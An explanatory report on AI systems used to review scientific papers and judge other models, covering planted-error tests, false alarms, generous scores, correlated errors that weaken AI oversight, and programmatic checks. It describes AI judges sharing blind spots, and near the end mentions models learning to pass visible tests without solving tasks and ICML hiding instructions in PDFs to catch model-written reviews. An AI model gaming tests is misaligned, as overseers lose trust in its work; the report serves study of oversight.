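Low scores also come from difficult tests. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write errors, then discarded any error that the model that wrote it could find in the altered paper or judged too easy. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's survived. This is a sensible way to build a test that will stay difficult for a while as models improve, but the resulting score of 39.1% is a poor guide to how often GPT-5 would catch an ordinary mistake.

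Some kinds of error, such as misreporting what a cited paper found, are hard for even good systems to catch. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this error is more common than invented references. Zubeldia and colleagues introduced it by altering sentences in papers. In the astrophysics papers, most systems caught few of these errors, and only one, SKEPTHICAL, caught more than 27%. It caught 47%. Zubeldia and colleagues built SKEPTHICAL themselves, and its design requires it to download and read the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them too, but never did. In the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 58% with the long prompt and without looking anything up, probably because they already knew much of that literature.

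Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. Teo and colleagues also tried their system on papers that had been withdrawn from arXiv because of an error. It identified the stated error in 16% of them, or 26% if raising a similar problem was enough. People who read a sample of the planted contradictions thought 34% didn't fit the sentences around them, which may have made some easier to spot. But the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while Teo and colleagues had planted their errors in AI papers. Some withdrawal notes were also too vague to match with a comment. One note mentioned only "a flaw in Lemma 9", and the strict count excluded a review that had questioned that lemma.

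### Systems that comment more catch more

The number of comments a system may make strongly affects its recall. In Xi and colleagues' test, each model ranked the passages it suspected of containing an error. GPT-5's first choice contained the planted error in 9.0% of papers, its first three choices included it in 19.2%, and its first ten in 39.1%.

Litvak's results show a similar pattern across systems. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing services, and the rest are general-purpose models.

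| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
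| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

The systems rank in the same order by number of comments as by errors caught, except that the top two swap places. Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer errors than the older Opus 4.6, but it also made fewer comments, so it may have been more selective rather than less able. Litvak warns against reading much into small gaps. Reviewer3 also did poorly in Nguyen and colleagues' test, scoring 26.5%. They suggest that it is designed to give authors a few high-priority comments, which a count of planted errors doesn't reward.

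A long list of comments from GPT-5.5 costs about 30 cents per paper, but somebody has to read it. With high reasoning, GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper. If checking each one took five minutes, the whole list would take more than four hours, nearly as long as reviewers say they spend on an entire review. Litvak's papers contained ten planted errors each, but in a paper with a single serious error, the reader would spend most of that time on other comments.

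Systems also leave out some of the errors they find when they shorten their lists. In the AAAI-26 system, the stage that assessed a paper's significance caught 53% of the errors of that type, but the share fell to 45% in the final review. ProReviewer recorded some errors in its log and then left them out of its review.

### How many of the complaints are wrong?

Most of these tests can't measure how often AI reviewers raise false alarms, because a system that criticises an unaltered passage may have found a real error that the authors overlooked, and only someone who knows the subject can tell. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, though he says that models raise illogical or fake errors.

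Zubeldia and colleagues estimated the false alarm rate from the unaltered copies. Excluding the two small open models, 1% to 9% of each system's flags were clearly false in astrophysics, and 3.5% to 23% in machine learning. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, and in machine learning 67% of those from the frontier systems were false.

The percentage of flags that are false can rise even when there are fewer false flags. With the short prompt, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 flags on machine learning papers were false, or 9%. With the long prompt, 9 of 69 were false, or 13%. The percentage rose because the model made fewer general comments, which are rarely wrong.

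AI panels judged the flags about citations and general content, and programs tested the numerical ones. For the mathematical flags, Zubeldia and colleagues used SKEPTHICAL's own checking module. This probably favours SKEPTHICAL, because its flags had already passed through the same kind of check. No expert checked any of these verdicts. Zubeldia and colleagues also set aside ambiguous flags rather than counting them as false.

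In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' original reviewers, and the rest came from three AI reviewers that read the same version of each paper.

| Reviewer | Comments that were correct | Comments that were correct, significant and well supported |
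|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

Roughly one AI comment in six was therefore wrong or unclear, about twice the rate of the best human reviewer. But the AI reviewers' correct comments were more often important, which is why GPT-5.2 is ahead in the last column. The AI reviewers could make at most five comments per paper, so these figures probably don't hold for a list of 50, which would have to include lower-confidence comments.

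Experts often disagreed about which comments were wrong. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the comments and agreed on correctness for 86% of them. Because most comments were correct, they would have agreed on many by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.28. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which reuses these ratings, adds that many of the comments the experts rejected were errors of judgment, such as demanding an unnecessary experiment, rather than errors of fact.

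Users also complain about false alarms and trivial comments. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview, the passage-by-passage system in their test, online for anyone to use. Of the 283 comments that users voted down, an AI judge classed 109 as false alarms and 49 as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these counts don't give an overall false alarm rate. In a survey about the AAAI-26 reviews, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews as better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also as more likely to contain errors and to dwell on minor points.

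### Do AI reviewers catch more than people?

GPT-5.5's 60% to 81% is not directly comparable with the 29% to 33% of major errors that reviewers found in the BMJ trial, because the BMJ's errors were flaws in randomised clinical trials, which none of these AI tests focused on. People also make fewer comments than GPT-5.5, which sometimes wrote 50 criticisms, compared with a median of seven in the human reviews that Kim, Yoon and colleagues collected.

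None of the eight studies gave its altered papers to human reviewers. The closest human result is the one review in 79 from Nihar Shah's experiment, which used different papers and errors. A good AI reviewer would probably notice more than a hurried person, since it reads every line and can rerun the calculations, but a fair test would need to give both the same papers, errors and limit on comments.

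### Generous scores

A reviewer can also find faults and approve the paper anyway, as the editors of the first Mathgen paper did. Alharbi had his two models score ICLR 2026 submissions from 1 to 10. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group.

He then had one of the models act as editor. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. Because the scores were so high, the rule must have accepted nearly every paper, so the false acceptance rate was probably close to 100%.

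*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found much the same in reviews written entirely by a language model. Their scores for soundness, presentation and contribution were well above human scores at every level of paper quality, and barely rose as quality improved. The wording can be generous too. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

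Not all newer models rate papers generously. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three recent models on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, and all three gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones. Gemini was still generous, even to some rejected papers. The OpenAI and Claude models rated rejected papers much as human reviewers did, but were harsher than them on papers chosen for talks.

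The number of faults a model finds may be more informative than its score. When GPT-5.5 ran OpenAIReview, it made an average of 22 comments on weak papers and 16 on strong ones, and in 83% of pairs it made more comments on the weaker paper. Nguyen and colleagues had picked these papers from the top and bottom of the range by citations, awards and review scores, which makes them easier to tell apart. *PRISM* (2026) compared ordinary accepted and rejected papers and found almost no difference in how five automated systems reviewed them, while human reviewers found more critical flaws in the rejected ones. The human reviewers had an advantage, since their reviews had helped the conference decide which papers to reject. The AAAI-26 system gave no scores or recommendations and left the decision to the human committee.

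## Do automated checkers share the blind spots of people and of each other?

Automated checkers often fail on the same items, and in the studies so far the most accurate ones have the largest share of their errors in common. Adding a second checker still helps, but much less than it would if the checkers erred independently. Language models also share some human weaknesses, such as a preference for longer answers, but they seem worse than people at noticing that something is missing.

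### What independence would mean

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 30%, and the second checker adds nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from their separate miss rates.

The same arithmetic applies to a person working with an AI checker. If each would miss 30% of flawed items, independently of the other, both would miss 9%. But if the person copies the AI's verdict on half of the items, together they miss 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 9%, or 19.5%, which is more than twice as many.

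### Pooling the reviewers in Litvak's test

In the test with 100 planted errors in psychology papers, the best single system caught 71. Litvak also pooled the systems' results, counting an error as caught if any system in the pool had caught it. All the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial reviewing services raised this to 93.

If the nine general-purpose rows in his results had missed errors independently, we could multiply their miss rates:

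$$0.29\times0.34\times0.40\times0.40\times0.41\times0.44\times0.48\times0.58\times0.64\approx0.0005$$

With 100 errors, this predicts about 0.05 joint misses, but there were nine. (Litvak also ran three Claude settings that have no row of their own. If he included them in the pool, the prediction would be lower still.)

Pooling the models still helped a great deal, cutting the number of missed errors from 29 to nine. If the others had caught only errors that the best model also caught, the pool would still have caught only 71. Litvak describes the models as surprisingly uncorrelated. That is fair compared with complete overlap, but they missed more of the same errors than independent models would have.

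The misses cluster for at least two reasons. Some of the nine rows are closely related, since they come from only three companies and two of the models appear twice, with different reasoning settings. Some errors are also hard for every system. If nine errors were impossible to catch and the models were independent on the other 91, we would expect 9.01 joint misses, almost exactly what Litvak found. The pooled total therefore can't distinguish between models that reason similarly and a test that contained nine very hard errors.

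Litvak reran the papers three times on the general-purpose models and found no additional errors, though he did not vary the settings that control randomness. Using different systems did uncover more errors. Refine.ink, one of the commercial services, found the most errors that nothing else caught. It was strong on statistics and methodological design but weak on causal inference.

The pool's nine rows also add up to 3,211 comments on ten papers, or about 35 for every error caught, compared with seven for GPT-5.5 alone. Many will be duplicates that a program could merge, but someone would still have to decide which of the rest are right.

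### Errors that leave nothing to point at

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed a paper's disclosures about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and its statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so we can't compare the catch rates for deleted and altered text.

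Language models have trouble with omissions even in a much easier setting. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a poem, number sequence or code change, along with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had an average F1 score of 69.6%. (F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are.) Its score of 40% on code changes was the highest of any model.

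When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. They suggest that removals are harder to detect because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model looks up relevant parts of its input. Each word in the input has a "key" that the model can match, but a deleted line leaves no key. Scores rose by about 36% on average when the researchers put a placeholder wherever they had removed something. This fits the explanation, but a placeholder also shows where to look, which would help any reader.

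The *AbsenceBench* result only partly explains Litvak's seven errors. An ordinary program could do the *AbsenceBench* task by comparing the two versions of a text line by line and listing every deletion. Litvak's systems were given only the altered paper, so finding a deletion required knowledge of what a complete paper should contain. The models tested in *AbsenceBench* are also well over a year old.

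Evidence from medical notes is closer to a reviewer's task. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges the transcript of a consultation and a note summarising it. Each flawed note also had an intact version, and the researchers measured how often a judge scored the flawed one lower. Random guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained an added or altered fact, and 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

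Different wording and repeated votes did not help much. The judges did better when they had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of judging directly whether anything was missing. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6.2% of intact ones.

People may be less prone to this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study with planted errors, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other objective errors. The physicians judged different notes, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that a person and an AI judge could usefully check the same note. Conversely, an AI may catch flaws that people miss. Almost every human reviewer in Nihar Shah's experiment missed a planted flaw, but GPT-4 could identify some of the flaws, according to Kim, Deng and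 colleagues.

### How researchers measure shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Studies of shared errors therefore need a measure that separates this agreement from a tendency to fail together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

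Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer 80% of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

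Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA. CAPA values were only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to be the main reason.

They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge from another company may therefore still be biased if its answers resemble those of the model it is judging.

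Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured more simply how often two models chose the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% across 349 models on another, where random choice would give 13%. The rate was higher for pairs of models that shared a developer or architecture, and for pairs of more accurate models.

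Random choice is a weak baseline because people who write multiple-choice questions usually include a tempting wrong answer, which two models with nothing in common could both choose. But agreement on wrong answers does harm whatever its cause. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, its judge gets 80% right, and both are wrong on 15%. The judge marks an answer as correct if it matches its own. If the model and judge choose the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both miss, the judge accepts 5 of the model's 40 wrong answers in every 100 questions, a false acceptance rate of 12.5%. If they do so on 60% of those questions, it accepts 9, and the rate rises to 22.5%.

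When Kim, Garg and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to it, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. This was because a judge could not recognise a right answer to a question it got wrong itself.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers often ask several models to vote, expecting the majority to be more reliable than any one of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

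Kohli converts the correlation between errors into a number of effective votes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the average of the nine votes is about as noisy as the average of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, far more often than independent judges would be. Differences in difficulty between items explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or about twice that with a finer measure of difficulty.

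People appeared more independent than the models, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes compared with 2.2 to 2.5, but this comparison favours people. The answer key is the majority's opinion, so a mistake that most people share counts as the right answer. Kohli also estimated the human figure by sampling from all the answers to each item, rather than by following individual people across items.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes on the same kind of question. Replacing one or two of the most accurate models in a small panel with weaker ones that made different mistakes could improve the panel. Finding these replacements relied on an answer key, so an overseer would need at least some items with known answers to do the same.

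The most recent models look even less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two judges that each err on 8% of items would both be wrong on 0.64% of items if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8%, which is roughly 60% of each judge's errors.

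Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong key. If 3% of the reference choices were wrong and two judges otherwise erred independently, their errors would still correlate at about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference choices for a panel of smaller models and saw little change. But those models were already wrong on more than a third of the items, so a few wrong reference choices would affect their results much less.

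| Study | Judges or models | Measure | Found | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Garg and colleagues | 71 models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kohli | 9 judges | Effective votes | 2.2 | 9 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 judges | Effective votes | 2.0 to 2.2 | 32 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, each with two prompts | Effective votes | 3.5 | 10 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models | Effective votes | 1.4 | 3 |

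A high number of effective votes doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than three frontier models voting alone (93.3%). The mixed panel did best on a second set of questions, about safety, where the strong models had little advantage over the weak ones. Adding weak judges seems to help in such cases.

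### One correct flag or a majority

The raw numbers are similar to Litvak's, though these results may look more pessimistic. In Litvak's test, the best model missed 29% of the errors, and every general-purpose model missed the same 9%. In Kohli's, the best judge was wrong on 28% of items, and all nine were wrong on 5%. If anything, failures overlapped more in Litvak's test.

The difference comes from how the checks are combined. Litvak gave the pool credit if a single system found the error. This is reasonable if a person can recognise a correct objection, such as one pointing out that a sum doesn't add up. In a vote, one judge with the right answer loses to eight with the wrong one, and a weak overseer often can't tell which judge to believe. Pooling therefore helps most with errors that are hard to find but easy to confirm.

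### Do AI judges like the same surface features as people?

Developers train many language models on human preferences, so AI judges could have inherited the raters' taste for long, confident or well-formatted answers. Most studies find that AI judges do favour such answers, often more than people do.

The bias with the most evidence is a preference for longer responses. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test in several languages, AI judges favoured longer responses more than human raters did, by 4.7 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, but two small models favoured length slightly less than people did. When people called a comparison a tie and the AI judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that the longer of two summaries won about 74% of comparisons,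 though this may not all be bias, because a longer summary may contain more of the article.

People have the same tendency. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to peer reviews that had been lengthened without adding useful information. In the researchers' own data from ICML 2026, area chairs tended to rate longer reviews higher, though those reviews may have been better.

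The gap between people and models appears larger for formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred answers with headings, lists and similar formatting 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges did so 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure comes from a tiny sample of two people and 30 pairs of answers.

Citations and confident wording can also sway AI judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes testing for "authority bias" by adding a book citation, a web reference or a quotation from a famous person to an answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and AI judges. An AI judge with this weakness might score a paper higher for the kind of invented reference that reviewers at NeurIPS missed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including assertive wording,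 and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several of them. The strong judges it names include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is no longer close to the frontier.

A judge can score well on accuracy because of such preferences. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that judge answers about images and tend to choose the more informative answer. That answer was wrong in only 32% of cases in the original test data, so a judge that always chose it without looking at the image would have scored 68%. The judges scored above 65%. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

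Not every study finds that automated judges favor longer answers. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found only weak correlations, at most 0.15, between an answer's length and its score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the models trained for the task but did not score higher for it. Answers with the top score were also shorter on average than those with the next-highest score. The size of the bias therefore depends on the judge and the task, and a developer can measure it before relying on a judge.

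### Does training on human ratings cause it?

A shared preference doesn't show that the models learned it from raters. Models also learn from human writing, in which longer and better-referenced texts may often be more informative. Wu's experiment with swapped labels, described above, is evidence against the idea that models simply inherit the preference from raters, because reward models still tended to favour length when the labels held no information about what people preferred.

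Researchers can test whether a feature sways a judge by changing only that feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), for instance, uses versions of the same answer rewritten to be vaguer or to contain less jargon. This can show that a judge responds to vagueness or jargon, but not where that response came from. To find the source, developers would have to train copies of one model with and without human ratings, keep everything else the same, and compare how the copies judge the rewritten answers.

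Hossain and colleagues ran a small experiment of roughly this form, but for shared errors rather than style. They trained three small models on preference data and found that the average correlation between the judges' errors was slightly lower than in versions without this training (0.153, down from 0.174). The training used only 100 steps and about 200 pairs, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer training of frontier models. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. That training often includes human ratings, along with other things. Human ratings could contribute to both the style biases and the shared errors, but nobody has yet isolated their effect.

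### When the reviewer asks a model

A human reviewer and an AI reviewer can only catch each other's mistakes if the human doesn't get the verdict from an AI system. ICML 2026 banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 165 of the 732 respondents under the ban (22.5%) said they had used a model anyway. The survey left out reviewers the conference had caught, so the true share may be higher.

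Among reviewers allowed to use a model for limited purposes, 36.5% reported at least one use that the rules explicitly prohibited. Some had asked it for feedback or questions to raise (24.2%), or for the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Another 40.7% had used one to check technical correctness, which the rules didn't mention. Many blamed their workload or said they didn't know what was allowed. One reviewer admitted being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

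The conference tried to catch violations of the ban by hiding instructions in the PDF files for any model that read them to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. About 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews contained both phrases. The organisers also ran the check on reviews under the more permissive policy and flagged 2.9%, although 91.5% of surveyed reviewers in that group said they had used a model. The check almost never wrongly flags a reviewer, but it misses anyone who asks a model for an opinion and then writes the review in their own words.

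The organisers also ran a randomised experiment that assigned reviewers under the ban to 10% of the papers whose authors accepted either policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of these 1,686 papers and 26.5% of the 15,191 others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

The experiment compared policies, and reviewers in both groups used models, so it doesn't show that language models have no effect on reviewers' verdicts. A second comparison, in which the organisers randomly assigned reviewers of the same paper to different policies, allows a rough estimate of how large an effect the experiment could have detected. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores went up to 0.07 points. If the ban stopped 69 of every 100 reviewers from using a model, as the survey figures suggest, then using one can't have raised scores by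 more than about 0.1 points on average. But Pangram classified 48% of these reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If the ban changed the behaviour of only 13 of every 100 reviewers, as that difference suggests, the effect could be as large as half a point.

Average scores also don't show whether reviewers found the errors in a paper. Two groups could accept the same share of papers but miss quite different errors, and this experiment had no planted errors to test for that.

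Other reviewers may have handed the whole task to a model. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, reports that Pangram's detector flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector and benefits from such findings, but in the independent tests described above, the detector rarely flagged reviews written without AI. Some of the flagged reviews may be human judgments that a model polished.

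ICLR 2026 had nearly four reviews for each submission. If the flagged reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers with four reviews would have received at least one, and about 20% two or more. An area chair who sees two reviewers raise the same objection would normally take it more seriously. But if both reviewers pasted in the output of the same model, or of two models that make the same mistakes, the second review adds little evidence. In the ICML survey, 75 of 160 area chairs said they had also used models, often to combine the views of several reviewers. Several people could therefore handle a paper while one model, or a few similar ones, did most of the checking.

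## Which checks work when the overseer cannot judge the content?

Another reviewer, human or AI, may make the same mistakes as the first. Checks that a program can run, such as looking up a reference, rerunning a calculation or verifying a proof, depend much less on anyone's opinion, and a confident tone doesn't change their results. But these checks cover only part of what an overseer needs to know. For the rest, overseers can use a second model to point out faults, and they can measure how often they are fooled.

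### Looking up references

Looking up a reference can verify that the cited work exists and that its authors, title and venue are right. For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built a program that searches several bibliographic databases, then searches the web for anything it can't find there. Scanning one whole conference cost about $0.04 per paper in computing. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), so checking all of them at that price would have cost less than $900.

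Russinovich and colleagues counted only works that don't exist and references with largely wrong author lists. Even so, they found that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two likely invented references. That share is well above the 1.1% of papers on GPTZero's list, which supports the view that the list was a minimum. But GPTZero's staff had checked every item on their list, and the count by Russinovich and colleagues includes real papers cited with badly garbled author lists.

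Several conferences screened references in 2026:

- ICLR (2026) ran an automated check on submissions. The program had a "significant false positive rate" and flagged, for example, real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs therefore reviewed the flags first, and the program chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, but let authors appeal.
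- ACL ran its check only after acceptance, when the authors no longer had to stay anonymous, which is why it had to withdraw acceptances.
- EMNLP, another leading conference on language processing, rejected 258 submissions with 1,166 authors, according to Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026). A paper failed if one cited title did not exist, or if at least half the authors were wrong in three or more references. Paperpal sells a reference checker of its own.
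- EACL will have GPTZero's program check every reference in submissions for its 2027 conference, and senior committee members will examine the flags. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and bar all the authors from the 2027 and 2028 conferences.

All four rely on people to confirm the flags, which takes most of the effort. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared reference checkers on a collection of real and faulty references in *HALLMARK*. The table shows some of their results. Its last column gives the precision each checker would have if 2% of references were faulty, a rate they consider realistic for a conference.

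| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the identifier only | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99% | 4% | 35% |

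If a paper has 50 references and one is faulty, Claude Opus 4.7 would also flag seven or eight real ones. At five minutes per flag, people would spend about 13,600 hours dismissing false alarms in 21,575 such papers. The best combination in the table would reduce this to about 3,300 hours. That is probably optimistic, because Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed bibtex-updater alongside the test. They also made most of the faulty references by altering real ones.

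The first row has low recall because a working identifier may belong to a different paper. In Ansari's example, a NeurIPS citation for "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" has an arXiv number that leads to a real paper with a different title and authors. A checker has to compare the title and authors as well as follow the link.

Searching databases can increase false alarms if the program treats one failed search as proof that a reference is fake. No database is complete, but GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. A better rule is to flag a reference only if every database lacks it, and to send unclear cases to a person. Models without search have particular trouble with recent papers. Without search, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of real references from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% of older ones.

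Checkers also disagree about what counts as an invented reference. Citing a real paper with the wrong venue is a mistake, but few people would call it fabrication. If flagging such a citation counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater does better alone than with the language model. An invented reference also doesn't prove that a model wrote the text. *HalluCitation Matters* notes that authors can copy one from a secondary source without opening the original.

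### A real reference may not support the claim

None of these programs shows whether the cited work supports the sentence that cites it. An author may cite a study as proof of a cause when it found only a correlation, and every detail of the reference will still be correct. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, tested 100 references from AI research tools that retrieve real papers and verify citations with code. The tools almost never invented a reference, but some of the real papers did not support the claims attached to them.

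A person or a model has to read the cited work to catch a misreported citation. Even SKEPTHICAL, an AI reviewer designed to do this, missed more than half of the misreported citations in the astrophysics test.

Routine screening may also make reference lists less informative. *HalluCitation Matters* recommends that authors run the same checks before submitting. This would remove many invented references, but reviewers could then no longer use those references as a sign of problems elsewhere in the paper. Once a program corrects reference lists automatically, a correct list will no longer be much evidence that anyone read the sources.

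### Running code and recomputing statistics

An overseer can run a program to check its outputs for particular inputs without understanding the code, but needs to know what the right outputs are.

Suppose a model writes a function that identifies leap years, and its rule is that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4. The function passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024. It fails on 1900 and 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The rule is wrong for three years in every 400. Twenty years picked at random would therefore miss the bug with probability

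$$(1-3/400)^{20}\approx 86\%$$

A tester who knows the century rule for leap years needs only one test to catch a program that omits it. Testing depends on the overseer knowing where a program is likely to fail, and a weak overseer may not know this. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, a wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote.

Professional test sets have had gaps too. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, added about 80 times as many tests to a standard set of programming tasks. The success rates of the 26 models they tried fell by up to 29% because the original tests had accepted wrong programs. Those models are now very old, but tests can still have this flaw. The problem gets worse if developers reward a model for passing tests it can see, because the model can then learn to pass those tests without solving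 the general problem. Hidden tests reduce this risk.

An overseer who cannot judge a paper's content can still check some of its statistics, because the numbers constrain one another. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating from 1 to 7, the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04, so it can be 3.44 or 3.48 but not 3.45. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) applied this check to 71 psychology articles and found at least one impossible average in about half of them. The check requires a calculator but no knowledge of psychology.

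A program called statcheck does something similar for significance tests. It uses the other numbers reported with a test to recalculate the p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be if there were no real effect. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) ran it on articles that had passed review at eight psychology journals. Half of the articles with such tests contained an inconsistent p-value, and in one in eight the error may have changed the conclusion.

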